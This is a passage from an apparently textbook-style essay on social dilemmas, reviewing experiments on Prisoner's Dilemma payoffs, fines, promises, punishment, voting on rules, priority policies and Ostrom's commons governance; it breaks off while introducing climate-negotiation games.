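Researchers can also ask players which outcome they prefer. T.K. Ahn, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker did this with 136 people in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, after the players had chosen but before they knew their partners' choices. Defecting while the partner cooperated paid substantially more than mutual cooperation, yet 40% of the players ranked mutual cooperation higher and another 27% were indifferent between the two. Some may have ranked the outcomes to justify the choice they had just made.

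How people rank the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on who their partner is. In *Transforming Social Dilemmas*, Peter Kollock (1998) had students rate the four outcomes with different partners in mind. They tended to rate mutual cooperation above exploiting the partner when the partner belonged to their own group, but were more likely to keep the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking with outsiders. The same monetary payoffs can therefore produce a Stag Hunt within a group and a Prisoner's Dilemma with outsiders, so measuring those payoffs is not enough to tell which game people are playing.

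The economist Amartya Sen had already applied this change of ranking to moral theory in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974). He considered two prisoners who each most prefer to defect while the other cooperates. If each acted as if he preferred mutual cooperation, and was assured that the other would do the same, both would be better off by their real, selfish preferences. The ranking they act on is that of the Stag Hunt, which Sen called the assurance game, so each still has to trust the other to cooperate. Sen's argument separates what people want from the ranking they choose to act on, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula treats the two as the same.

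A fixed formula also leaves out motives that depend on how other people behave. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes aversion to inequality from reciprocity, a wish to answer friendly acts with kindness and hostile ones with harm, even when there is nothing to gain. If Ben stays at home because he is ill, a reciprocal Ana may dig for both of them. If he stays at home to take advantage of her, she may refuse, although the water and the work are the same in both cases.

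### When people turn down a win-win game

Concern for the other player can also make a game worse. Between 1959 and 1962, psychologists and philosophers at Ohio State University published some of the earliest experiments on two-person games, beginning with *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games* (Scodel, Minas and colleagues, 1959). The strangest result appeared in the second report, *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II* (Minas, Scodel and colleagues, 1960). In Game H4, R was 4, T was 3, S was 1 and P was 0. This is Concord, and a player earned exactly one more unit by cooperating, whatever the partner did. Yet at least one player defected in 72% of plays. If partners chose independently, about 47% of all choices were defections.

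Minas and colleagues concluded that players were moved "in good part by a maximization-of-difference". A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4 but finishes 2 ahead of the partner instead of level. For someone who cares only about that difference, in every game matching choices are worth 0, defecting alone is worth T − S, and cooperating alone is worth S − T. Defecting therefore gains such a player T − S whatever the partner does, so it is the better choice whenever T is greater than S.

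Concord (R > T > S > P) therefore fails with such players, but Harmony (R > S > T > P) still works, because a lone defector gets less than the player who cooperated. R and P don't affect these players' choices, so raising the reward for mutual cooperation by any amount would achieve nothing.

*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that reinterprets these experiments, suggests a milder motive. In its model, players care about their own payoffs but lose α for every unit by which they fall behind. In Game H4, a lone cooperator's effective payoff is then 1 − 2α. If α is above one half, that is less than the 0 from mutual defection, and Concord has become a Stag Hunt. Its tipping point is

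1 − 1/(2α).

When α is 1, that is one half. At Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467, α is slightly too low to turn Concord into a Stag Hunt.

The model does not fit the essay's account of the players, which says some would rather get 3 while their partner gets 1 than get 4 each. A dislike of being behind can't explain that preference, because neither player is behind when both get 4. These players would have to like being ahead, which means a negative β. Both motives lead to defection, so the 72% figure doesn't show which one players had, but the remedies differ. A player who fears falling behind will cooperate with a partner he trusts, while one who enjoys being ahead will take advantage of that partner.

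Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people have a negative β, meaning they enjoy being ahead of others, but left them out because they have almost no effect in the games they studied. In the public-goods games, for example, a selfish person defects anyway, so a taste for winning changes little. It does change the outcome in Concord, where a selfish person cooperates.

There are less interesting explanations for Game H4. The essay acknowledges that early laboratories did not routinely check that participants understood the payoffs. Philip Gallo and Charles McClintock suggested in 1965 that players with little money at stake may relieve the boredom by turning the game into a contest. Later experiments on whether larger stakes increase cooperation gave conflicting results.

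#### Better evidence from a fair in Barcelona

A larger experiment supports the idea that some people compete even in Concord. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) recruited 541 people of different ages and backgrounds at a fair. R was always 10 and P always 5, while T, S and the partner changed at random from round to round. Players earned lottery tickets in proportion to their points. They cooperated 29% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas, 40% in Chicken, 46% in Stag Hunts and 80% in Concord and Harmony combined.

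The researchers then used a computer to sort the players by their behaviour, without relying on any theory of what groups to expect. Most players fell into four groups, which the researchers named.

| Group | Share of players | When they mostly cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | When R is above T, S is above P and S is at least T |
| Pessimists | 21% | When S is above P |
| Optimists | 20% | When R is above T |
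| Trustful | 17% | Almost always |

The other 12% seemed to choose at random. The envious group cooperated in Harmony but not in Concord, as the argument about differences implies. If all the groups kept strictly to their rules, about 64% of players would cooperate in Concord and 94% in Harmony. The two games took up roughly equal areas of the experiment, so the average would be about 79%, close to the 80% observed. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues say that lack of trust or a wish for status could explain the envious group's behaviour as well as envy.

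Optimists respond only to greed and pessimists only to fear, so a fine that turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt would get the optimists to cooperate but not the pessimists. Insurance that turns it into Chicken would do the opposite. To get the envious to cooperate as well, a village with the greed-heavy payoffs would have to make S at least equal to T. A fine on every defection would need to be at least 5 instead of just over 2, but a transfer from lone defector to lone cooperator would need to rise only from just over 2 to 2.5, because it lowers T and raises S by the same amount.

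Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, model how a competitive outlook could persist in a whole society. In their model, populations with the same material payoffs but different attitudes to risk and loss settle into different games, some cooperative and some close to zero-sum. The model implies that trying to change people's beliefs directly will probably fail unless their lives also become less risky. This is a hypothesis to test in fieldwork, since the results come only from equations and simulations.

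### Do states care who gains more?

Political scientists have had the same argument about governments. Joseph Grieco, a *realist* who held that states must always worry about one another's power, proposed in 1988 that a state subtracts from its own payoff k times the amount by which its partner's payoff is larger, or adds k times the difference if its partner's is smaller. This adjustment raises both greed and fear by k(T − S), whereas the sharing contracts of Willis and colleagues lower both by a fraction of the same gap. With the payoffs of Game H4 and k at 1, T becomes 5 and S becomes −1, while R stays at 4 and P at 0. This turns a game in which each state gains from cooperating, whatever the other does, into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

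Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this problem is serious mainly when there are only two states. If two rivals each gain 2 from an agreement, neither moves ahead of the other. But suppose there are ten equal states, and each compares itself with the average of the other nine. The same agreement between two of them puts each partner about 1.8 ahead of that average. Even a state that cared only about its relative position would then want the agreement, though it might still be tempted to cheat.

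Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned whether states need to value relative gains at all. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gets ahead now may be able to use its advantage in a later war. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, falling behind is dangerous and cooperation breaks down. When those losses are too high, the same gap does no harm and the states can cooperate. States that seem to envy each other's gains may therefore be protecting their own future payoffs, which a table of only the first year's payoffs leaves out.

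The distinction matters for the essay's main political example, North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The agreement broke down, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* compares this with the defections in Game H4, but it also cites analysts who say the regime came to see nuclear weapons as essential to its survival. If so, giving them up was never worth more to North Korea than keeping them, and the game was never Concord.

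### When a fine changes the motive

If players act on effective payoffs, a fine may change more than the money. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents picked up their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups rose to about twice their earlier level, and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine about three months later. There was no such change at the four centres that never had a fine.

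Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on the staff, but after the fine saw the extra time as a service they could buy. They also suggest that parents hadn't known what the centre would do if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. The study measured arrivals and not motives, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

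A fine could backfire by removing guilt, as the farmers' payoffs show. Suppose Ana's β is 0.5 in the greed-heavy dilemma. Staying at home while Ben digs is worth 2.5 to her, so she prefers to dig with him for 3. The village now fines lone defectors 1. If she treats the fine as full payment for her absence and her β falls to 0, staying at home is worth 4, and she is back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The fine would have to be above 2 to make her prefer digging again. If the village abolished the fine and her guilt didn't return, staying at home would be worth 5.

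Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999) found a similar pattern in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Their participants played managers deciding whether to keep to an industry agreement on pollution. Fewer complied under a weak sanction than under none, and those facing the sanction were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Once people were weighing costs, a strong sanction did better than a weak one. Fines are therefore dangerous when they are large enough to make people think about a choice in business terms but too small to make complying the more profitable option.

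Fines can also affect what people believe about each other. In *Undermining Trust and Cooperation*, Laetitia Mulder and three co-authors (2006) had some groups play with a sanction on defectors and then removed it. Members of these groups trusted one another less than members of groups that had never had a sanction, and where trust had initially been high, they also cooperated less. If Ben digs while there is a fine, Ana can't tell whether he would have dug without one. This suggests a risk in Helbing and Lozano's sixth route, which ends by withdrawing a measure once everyone cooperates. In their model, people go on expecting cooperation because they have seen it, but real people may attribute that cooperation to the measure.

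There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer when the care providers due to receive them faced fines for delay. This agrees with the result from Haifa, though it concerns organisations rather than parents.

### When incentives and motives reinforce each other

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's concern for others but sometimes strengthened it. They argue that the effect depends largely on what people infer from an incentive about the person who set it and the kind of situation they are in. For example, people may resent a fine if it signals distrust, but it may remind them of an obligation if it marks a shared rule.

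A sanction can help by reassuring people who already want to cooperate. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing Free Riders*, found that people cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for defecting, even if they themselves would not be. Their own payoffs hadn't changed, so the sanction must have worked by changing what they expected others to do. A player whose preferences make the game a Stag Hunt may need only that reassurance to cooperate.

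Aversion to being behind makes people more afraid of cooperating alone, but it can also support cooperation by making them willing to give up money to reduce a defector's payoff. According to Fehr and Schmidt, someone who is behind and has an α of 1 will give up a dollar if it costs the other player at least two. Someone with an α of 4 will do so if it costs the other player at least $1.25. Selfish players who know this have a reason to cooperate. In a group experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, about 80% of players contributed everything in the last round when they could punish one another, while most contributed little or nothing when they couldn't. One person who strongly resents being exploited may be enough to keep a whole group cooperating if that person can punish defectors, but would otherwise be among the first to stop cooperating.

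## Do rules that change the payoffs work, and will people choose them?

Players can change the payoffs without an outside authority by punishing defectors or by promising, before the game, to pay for cooperation. Experimenters have tested both methods and have also let groups vote on a fine.

### Promises to pay

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed a two-stage procedure. First, each player makes a binding promise to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Then, after seeing both promises, they play the game.

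Suppose Ben promises to pay Ana 2.2 if she digs, in the greed-heavy dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. She gets the money whether or not he digs, so her greed and fear both fall by 2.2, and digging becomes her dominant strategy. Her own promise to Ben doesn't affect her choice, because whether she owes him money depends only on whether he digs.

James Andreoni and Varian tested the procedure in 1999. Charness, Fréchette and Qin report in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2005) that cooperation in that experiment rose from 26% to 50% when players could make promises. They then ran a harder test. The table shows how promises consistent with the theory would change one game from each experiment.

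| Game | Player | T, R, P, S before | Promises to pay | T, R, P, S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | Row | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 5 | 4, 5, 3, 4 |
| Andreoni and Varian | Column | 11, 7, 4, 0 | 4 | 7, 8, 4, 5 |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 1 | Row | 52, 40, 28, 8 | 12 | 40, 44, 28, 24 |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 1 | Column | 60, 52, 24, 8 | 16 | 44, 48, 24, 20 |

In Andreoni and Varian's game, the promises make cooperation dominant for both players, while in Game 1 they produce a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 50%. The results differ because each player's greed equals their fear in Andreoni and Varian's game, so a promise that outweighs one outweighs both. In Game 1, each player's fear is larger than their greed. A promise that outweighs only greed is enough to make mutual cooperation stable, and a player who expects cooperation has no reason to offer more.

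Charness and colleagues had 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play one of three prisoner's dilemmas for 25 rounds with changing partners. Two thirds of the students could make promises.

| Game | Row's greed and fear | Column's greed and fear | Pair's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
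| 1 | 12 and 20 | 8 and 16 | 40 | 16% | 54% |
| 2 | 8 and 16 | 8 and 16 | 40 | 18% | 68% |
| 3 | 8 and 24 | 8 and 28 | 20 | 11% | 43% |

Promises worked least well in Game 3, where players had the most to fear and the least to gain. Even in Games 1 and 2, cooperation fell well short of the 100% the theory predicts. One reason is that about a third of the pairs of promises were too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Other promises only just matched what the recipient could gain by defecting against a cooperator, so the recipient would earn the same either way. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both promises exceeded that amount.

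Fairness seems to have mattered too. When players in Game 1 made promises that the theory allows, both cooperated 77% of the time if the promises were equal, but only 40% if the promises widened the gap between their earnings. Each figure comes from only about 20 cases, but Games 2 and 3 show the same pattern. The students may have been unusually good at this task, because the researchers sought people with high grades or a background in mathematics or science.

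#### Promises that distort the game

Varian's procedure allows only one kind of promise, a payment for the other player's cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie let players promise payments that depend on any combination of choices. They proved that the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing, because players may use their promises to change the game in their own favour.

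In the greed-heavy dilemma, for example, suppose Ana promises to pay Ben 1.1 if he digs while she stays at home. Staying at home is still her dominant strategy. Ben knows this, so he digs, because he now gets 1.1 by digging and 1 by staying at home. Ana gets 3.9, which is more than the 3 she would get if they dug together. The pair's total is 5 instead of the 6 they would get by digging together, and Ben does all the work for only 0.1 more than he would get if neither of them dug.

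Ben could try to prevent this by promising to pay Ana for digging, but she could cancel the effect by promising to hand the money back. He could also make her the same offer she made him. Digging together gives them only 6 to share, so they can't both get 3.9, and at least one always has a reason to upset the agreement. A court that enforced only Varian's kind of promise would rule out Ana's scheme.

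Charness and colleagues also warn that rival firms could use even Varian's kind of promise to sustain a cartel at their customers' expense.

### Punishment by other players

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. Members could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 for each token contributed. If the other three all make the same choice, a player faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 44 by keeping everything while the others contribute everything (T), 32 if everyone contributes everything (R), 20 if nobody contributes (P) and 8 by contributing everything alone (S).

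In one version, members saw what the others had contributed and could then punish them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings by 10%, and the first point cost the punisher one token. If three contributors each gave a lone defector one point, T would fall from 44 to 30.8, just below R. This would remove greed, but only for players who expected the others to punish. A selfish player wouldn't punish in the last round, because punishing costs money and could bring no later benefit.

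Fehr and Schmidt report that many people punished anyway, and that most members of groups that stayed together contributed everything in the last round. Even when the groups changed every round, members contributed over half of their tokens on average, compared with about a fifth when they couldn't punish.

Punishment offsets some of these gains by destroying earnings. Punishing the lone defector takes 13.2 tokens from the defector and 3 from the punishers, a total loss of 16.2. If the defector then contributes fully, the group gains 12 tokens a round, so it needs at least two more rounds of cooperation to recover the loss. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that groups with punishment earned less than groups without it over 10 rounds, but more over 50.

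In another 2008 experiment, Anna Dreber and three co-authors added a costly punishment option to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two people. Cooperation increased but average earnings didn't, and the highest earners rarely used the option.

People can also punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar group experiment in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was much rarer in others, such as Boston and Nottingham. Groups with more of this punishment contributed less. Punishing cooperators lowers R and S, which increases greed and fear, so allowing punishment can make the dilemma worse.

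### Does it help if the group chose the rule?

A group could avoid some of these problems by adopting a common fine. Several experiments have found that fines and rewards work better when a group votes for them, but people who vote for a fine may be more cooperative anyway. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the effect of voting from differences between the voters.

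In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each time. They then voted on whether to change the payoffs for another ten rounds. The change amounted to a 12-point fine for defecting when the other player cooperated, though the instructions didn't mention fines. Arrows show the payoffs that would change.

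| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 50, 50 | 10, 60 → 10, 48 |
| **Row defects** | 60, 10 → 48, 10 | 40, 40 |

Greed is 10 in the original game, so the fine is just large enough to produce a Stag Hunt. But fear is still 30, and a player whose partner cooperates gains only 2 by cooperating instead of defecting. The trust threshold is therefore 30/32, or about 94%.

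After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If the votes counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If they didn't, the computer picked one of the two games at random. Students learned which game they would play and whether the votes had decided it, but not how many people had voted each way. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether the votes had decided their game. The table gives their cooperation rates in the first round after the vote.

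| Student's own vote | Game | Votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | With the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | With the fine | 41% | 42% |
| For the fine | Without the fine | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | Without the fine | 15% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated far more when their group had voted it in than when it was imposed on them. Among those who had voted against it, how the fine was chosen made no difference at first. Overall, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to differences between the voters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

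#### What does the vote add?

A successful vote might reassure supporters by showing that others in the group also want the fine. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran new sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually ignored the votes but gave each group partial information about them. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters cooperated 62.5% of the time if they knew at least two members had voted for it, and 64% if they knew at most two had. Knowing about the votes therefore explained little of the difference.

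Another possibility is that choosing a rule together creates a shared expectation that people will follow it, which could matter a lot in a game where players need to be 94% sure of each other's cooperation. The effect appeared mainly among supporters with lower scores on a standard mathematics test, 86% of whom cooperated under a fine the group had chosen and 38% under one the computer had imposed. Among supporters with higher scores, the figures were 77% and 76%. These groups were small, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

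The best check on the result compares groups with tied votes, because only luck determines which game they play. Over the ten rounds, tied groups cooperated 52% of the time when the computer counted the votes and 44% when it imposed the fine itself. With only 11 such groups, the difference was not reliably significant.

A later working paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect by applying a new statistical method to the same data, so this isn't an independent replication. It found no effect in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. This fits the idea that a vote helps people coordinate, since they had nothing to coordinate in the new task.

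A vote may also matter because it affects how money is spent. In *Outcomes or participation* (2023), an experiment on taxes, people paid more when they had a say, mostly because they wanted the money to go to purposes they accepted.

Players still feared cooperating alone after choosing the fine. Over all ten rounds, cooperation averaged 65% in groups that had voted the fine in and 33% in groups where the computer had imposed it. Cooperation averaged 89% in the seven groups that had voted unanimously for the fine and had their votes counted.

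### Why do people vote to keep the dilemma?

Forty-seven percent of the Brown students voted against the fine, and they weren't necessarily wrong. If two players independently cooperate a third of the time under the fine, each averages about 36 points, less than the 40 they get when both always defect.

*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) tested a reform without this risk. The reform taxes cooperating by 1 and defecting by 4.

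| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 9, 9 → 8, 8 | 3, 11 → 2, 7 |
| **Row defects** | 11, 3 → 7, 2 | 5, 5 → 1, 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff, but it turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Concord, which the researchers call the Harmony Game. Self-interested players would get 5 each in the dilemma and 8 each in Concord.

The experiment involved 768 students at Brown and the University of California, Berkeley. Most began with five rounds of the dilemma, each with a different partner. When a computer then chose the game at random, cooperation averaged 92% in Concord and 16% in the dilemma. But when students voted on which game to play, 53.6% chose the dilemma.

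#### Underestimating other people's response

Voting against the tax makes sense for someone who thinks it will hardly change what others do. Suppose a player always makes the more profitable choice, which is to defect in the dilemma and cooperate in Concord. If a share b of the others cooperate in the dilemma, defecting pays 5 + 6b on average. If a share c cooperate in Concord, cooperating pays 2 + 6c on average. The player should therefore vote for the tax only if it would raise cooperation by more than 50 percentage points.

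Students expected an average increase of 35 points, but the actual increase was 76. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote for the dilemma. They saw what the tax would cost them but underestimated how much they would gain from its effect on others' behavior.

Students might have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify their votes, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students. Each student's partner was a computer that copied the behaviour of earlier groups, and the researchers fixed the student's own choices in advance. Half of the students saw results from groups that had cooperated 50% of the time in both games. The other half saw results from groups that had cooperated 17% of the time in the dilemma and 83% in Concord. About 76% of the first half voted for the dilemma, compared with 42% of the second. The two halves differed only in the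 information they received, so beliefs about others must have influenced their votes. Concern for a partner can't explain the votes, because the partner was a computer.

Some students began with Concord and could switch to the dilemma, which the instructions described as adding a subsidy. Half of them voted to switch, so attachment to the familiar game doesn't explain the result, and dislike of the word "tax" can't be the main reason for it.

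Some people may also have failed to foresee how their own choices would change. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that about a third of voters assumed they would keep making the same choice after the game changed. This estimate depends on a statistical model, because the researchers didn't ask students what they themselves expected to do.

#### Learning from experience

When students voted before each of five rounds, support for the dilemma fell from 51% to 28%. Because the majority decided, the share who had to play it fell further, from 45% to 10%. But some students didn't learn from experience. About three quarters of those who still chose the dilemma in the last vote had already played Concord, and most of them had seen enough extra cooperation there to make the tax worthwhile.

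Understanding the game may help people choose efficient rules. In the 2010 experiment, students with higher mathematics scores were more likely to vote for the fine. A review by Dal Bó describes another experiment in which support for efficient rules seemed to depend on how well people understood their situation. However, the students who did better in a guessing game that tests strategic reasoning were no more likely to vote for the tax that produced Concord.

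### A reform that pessimists can support

In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) looked for a reform that would appeal to people who expect others to keep defecting, instead of trying to correct voters' beliefs. Their *priority policy* gives a prize to a player who cooperates while the other defects, and penalises the defector. In their experiment the prize equals the penalty, so the policy works like the village's transfer from a farmer who stays at home to one who digs.

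For example, some countries give registered organ donors priority if they need a transplant themselves. Someone who doubts that others will register has a strong reason to register, because it would move them ahead of everyone else. If everyone registers, nobody gains a place in the queue, but more organs become available.

Ghidoni and colleagues used the same dilemma as the earlier study, with payoffs of 11, 9, 5 and 3. Participants in Valencia played it for five rounds and then voted on one of three reforms, with 120 people voting on each reform.

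| Reform | T | R | P | S | New game | Votes for the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on defecting | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Concord | 27.5% |
| Same taxes, plus a priority transfer of 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Harmony | 41.7% |
| Priority transfer of 8 and no taxes | 3 | 9 | 5 | 11 | Deadlock with the choices reversed | 70% |

All three reforms make cooperation dominant, but they differ in what they offer a pessimist, who plans to cooperate but expects the other player to defect. The pessimist expects to get S, the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects, and compares it with the 5 that each player gets from mutual defection now. S is 2 with the tax alone, 7 with the tax and priority, and 11 with priority alone. A pessimist therefore has reason to vote for either reform that includes priority, even without believing that it will work. If it does work,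 both players cooperate and nobody pays or receives the transfer.

Under the pure priority policy, mutual cooperation is stable and no other outcome would be better for both players, so the policy ends the dilemma without requiring trust. It doesn't create a win-win game, because each player would most like to be the only one who cooperates and ranks mutual cooperation second. The full ranking is S > R > P > T, which is the ranking of Deadlock with cooperating and defecting swapped.

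#### Why priority worked better without taxes

Many voters were too optimistic about the dilemma and too pessimistic about the reform. Someone who expects 40% of others to cooperate in the dilemma expects to get 7.4 by defecting. If they also expect everyone else to defect after the reform, they will reject priority with taxes, because they expect to get at most 7 from it. The pure priority policy gives a cooperator at least 9 whatever the other player does, which is better than defecting in the dilemma for anyone who expects fewer than two thirds of others to cooperate there.

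Ghidoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Support for the tax depended heavily on how much cooperation people expected after the reform. This link was weaker when the tax included priority, and close to zero for the pure priority policy. Nearly two thirds of those who voted for the dilemma were both too pessimistic about the reform and too optimistic about the dilemma.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the last increase in support came from removing the taxes, because the transfer also rose from 5 to 8. Votes on the same payoffs can also vary a lot between groups. Among the American students, 47% of those in the most similar version supported the tax, compared with 27.5% in Valencia.

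Experience reduced opposition to both reforms that included taxes. After five more rounds, votes for the dilemma fell by 13 to 18 percentage points. They didn't fall significantly under the pure priority policy, which about 30% of voters had opposed from the start even though it offered most voters a clear gain.

A priority policy also needs a way to identify lone cooperators and a prize people believe they will receive. Ghidoni and colleagues show mathematically that such policies can work in larger groups and pay for themselves, but their experiment tested only pairs.

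### Moving to a better game

In these votes, most people had to judge a game they had never played. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), instead had 84 participants play 30 rounds of a contribution game and choose before each round between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group whose members couldn't. Participants also saw how people in both groups had done.

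Only about a third of participants chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than nine in ten were in it, and they contributed almost everything. The few people left in the other group contributed almost nothing. Many newcomers to the group with sanctions started contributing more as soon as they arrived, and some began to punish defectors, even though this cost them money.

The participants were as reluctant as the voters at first, but they could see the results of the other rules before living under them, and they could move without persuading a majority. The people who moved first may also have been the most willing to cooperate and to punish, which would have given the new group a good start. A village that imposed the same rules on everyone at once would include its most reluctant members from the beginning.

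Two farmers who share a ditch can't move one at a time to a ditch with better rules. They could agree to try a new rule for a few seasons before voting on whether to keep it, and Ghidoni and colleagues recommend pilot schemes for this reason. But a trial helps only if people cooperate during it. A fine that creates a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 94% might produce several bad seasons, after which the farmers could reasonably vote to abolish it.

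## What do treaties and shared resources show?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which game people are playing. Herders and governments have no payoff table, and an outsider sees only what they do. A bare pasture looks the same whether the herders are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, don't trust each other enough in a Stag Hunt, or are in Deadlock because careful grazing isn't worth the effort. But these games need different remedies. Bruns and Kimmich warn that punishment may help solve some dilemmas but do harm when the problem is coordination.

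### One pasture, several games

According to Bruns, the choice of model depends on how bad failed cooperation would be and how good joint care would be. In the table, two herders can each limit their herd or add animals, and each loses 3 if the pasture is ruined.

| The pasture | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overgrazing leaves some grass | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
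| Joint care makes the grass much richer | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |
| Overgrazing by both herders ruins it | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Chicken |
| Overgrazing by either herder ruins it | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Stag Hunt |

The last two rows show that a risk of collapse isn't enough to tell which game the herders are playing. If one herder's restraint can save the pasture, each would rather hold back alone than see it ruined, which removes fear. If one herder's overgrazing can ruin it, holding back alone saves nothing, so fear remains. But greed disappears, because adding animals while the other herder holds back now destroys the pasture.

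Badly designed rules can also create a dilemma. Bruns describes fisheries where the authorities shorten the season and crews respond by buying bigger, faster boats to catch as much as they can in the time allowed. Every crew would be better off if they all spent less, but each gains by outspending the others.

### How villages change the payoffs

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found no single set of rules that worked everywhere, but the long-lasting systems tended to follow the same design principles. In *Changing Commons*, Bruns (2013) points out that rules on boundaries, cost-sharing, monitoring and sanctions change the payoffs that users expect.

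**Boundaries** protect R, because outsiders can't take the grass that members have saved. **Monitoring** makes fines effective by raising the chance of getting caught, and a fine lowers both greed and fear by its size multiplied by that chance. **Sharing the work and the grass fairly** keeps R above T for everyone. A herder who does most of the work and gets little of the grass may still prefer to defect, and one such herder is enough to make mutual cooperation unstable.

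**Graduated sanctions** are harder to explain by payoffs alone. A first offender often pays very little, perhaps less than the offence was worth, and only repeat offenders face heavy penalties. Ostrom's explanation is that people are willing to follow a rule as long as most others do. A small fine shows the offender that someone is watching and shows everyone else that they aren't the only ones complying, so it raises trust even when it is too small to remove greed. A heavy fine for breaking the rule once in an emergency might only cause resentment.

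#### The cows of Törbel

One of Ostrom's main cases is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Its families own their fields privately but share the high summer pasture. They have had written rules for the pasture since 1483, and a rule from 1517 forbids anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter.

The winter rule ties each family's use of the pasture to the hay from its own land, so nobody can buy extra cows in spring and fatten them on common grass. The rule is also easy to check, because the villagers count the cows when the herd goes up. A local official fines anyone who sends too many and keeps half of the money, which helps with the problem Oliver raised, that group members may leave punishment to others. Families receive cheese according to how many cows they sent, and usually contribute labour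 or fees for paths, huts and other upkeep on the same basis.

The rules have lasted for centuries, and their details fit the theory closely. But Törbel's families also depend on one another in many other ways, and a family that cheated could damage its reputation as well as having to pay the fine. Without another village for comparison, we can't tell whether the rules, this mutual dependence or concern for reputation kept the herds small. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles, but most such studies compare places that differ in many ways besides their rules.

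Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) came closer to separating norms from payoffs. They ran an experiment to measure how many members of 49 forest groups in Ethiopia were willing to cooperate if others did. Groups with more such people had healthier forests, and these people spent more time on patrol. So norms mattered, partly because the people who held them did the monitoring that lowers the payoff from cheating. The field evidence supports a combination of norms and payoffs better than either alone.

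### Why the size of the climate risk decides the game

Climate negotiations have no village assembly or official who can fine a country. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, asked which of the 144 two-player games could describe them. Each country either abates its emissions or pollutes. They kept only games that met two conditions:

- Both countries prefer mutual abatement to mutual pollution, so R is above P.
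- Each country is better off when the other abates, whatever it does itself, so R is above S and T is above P.

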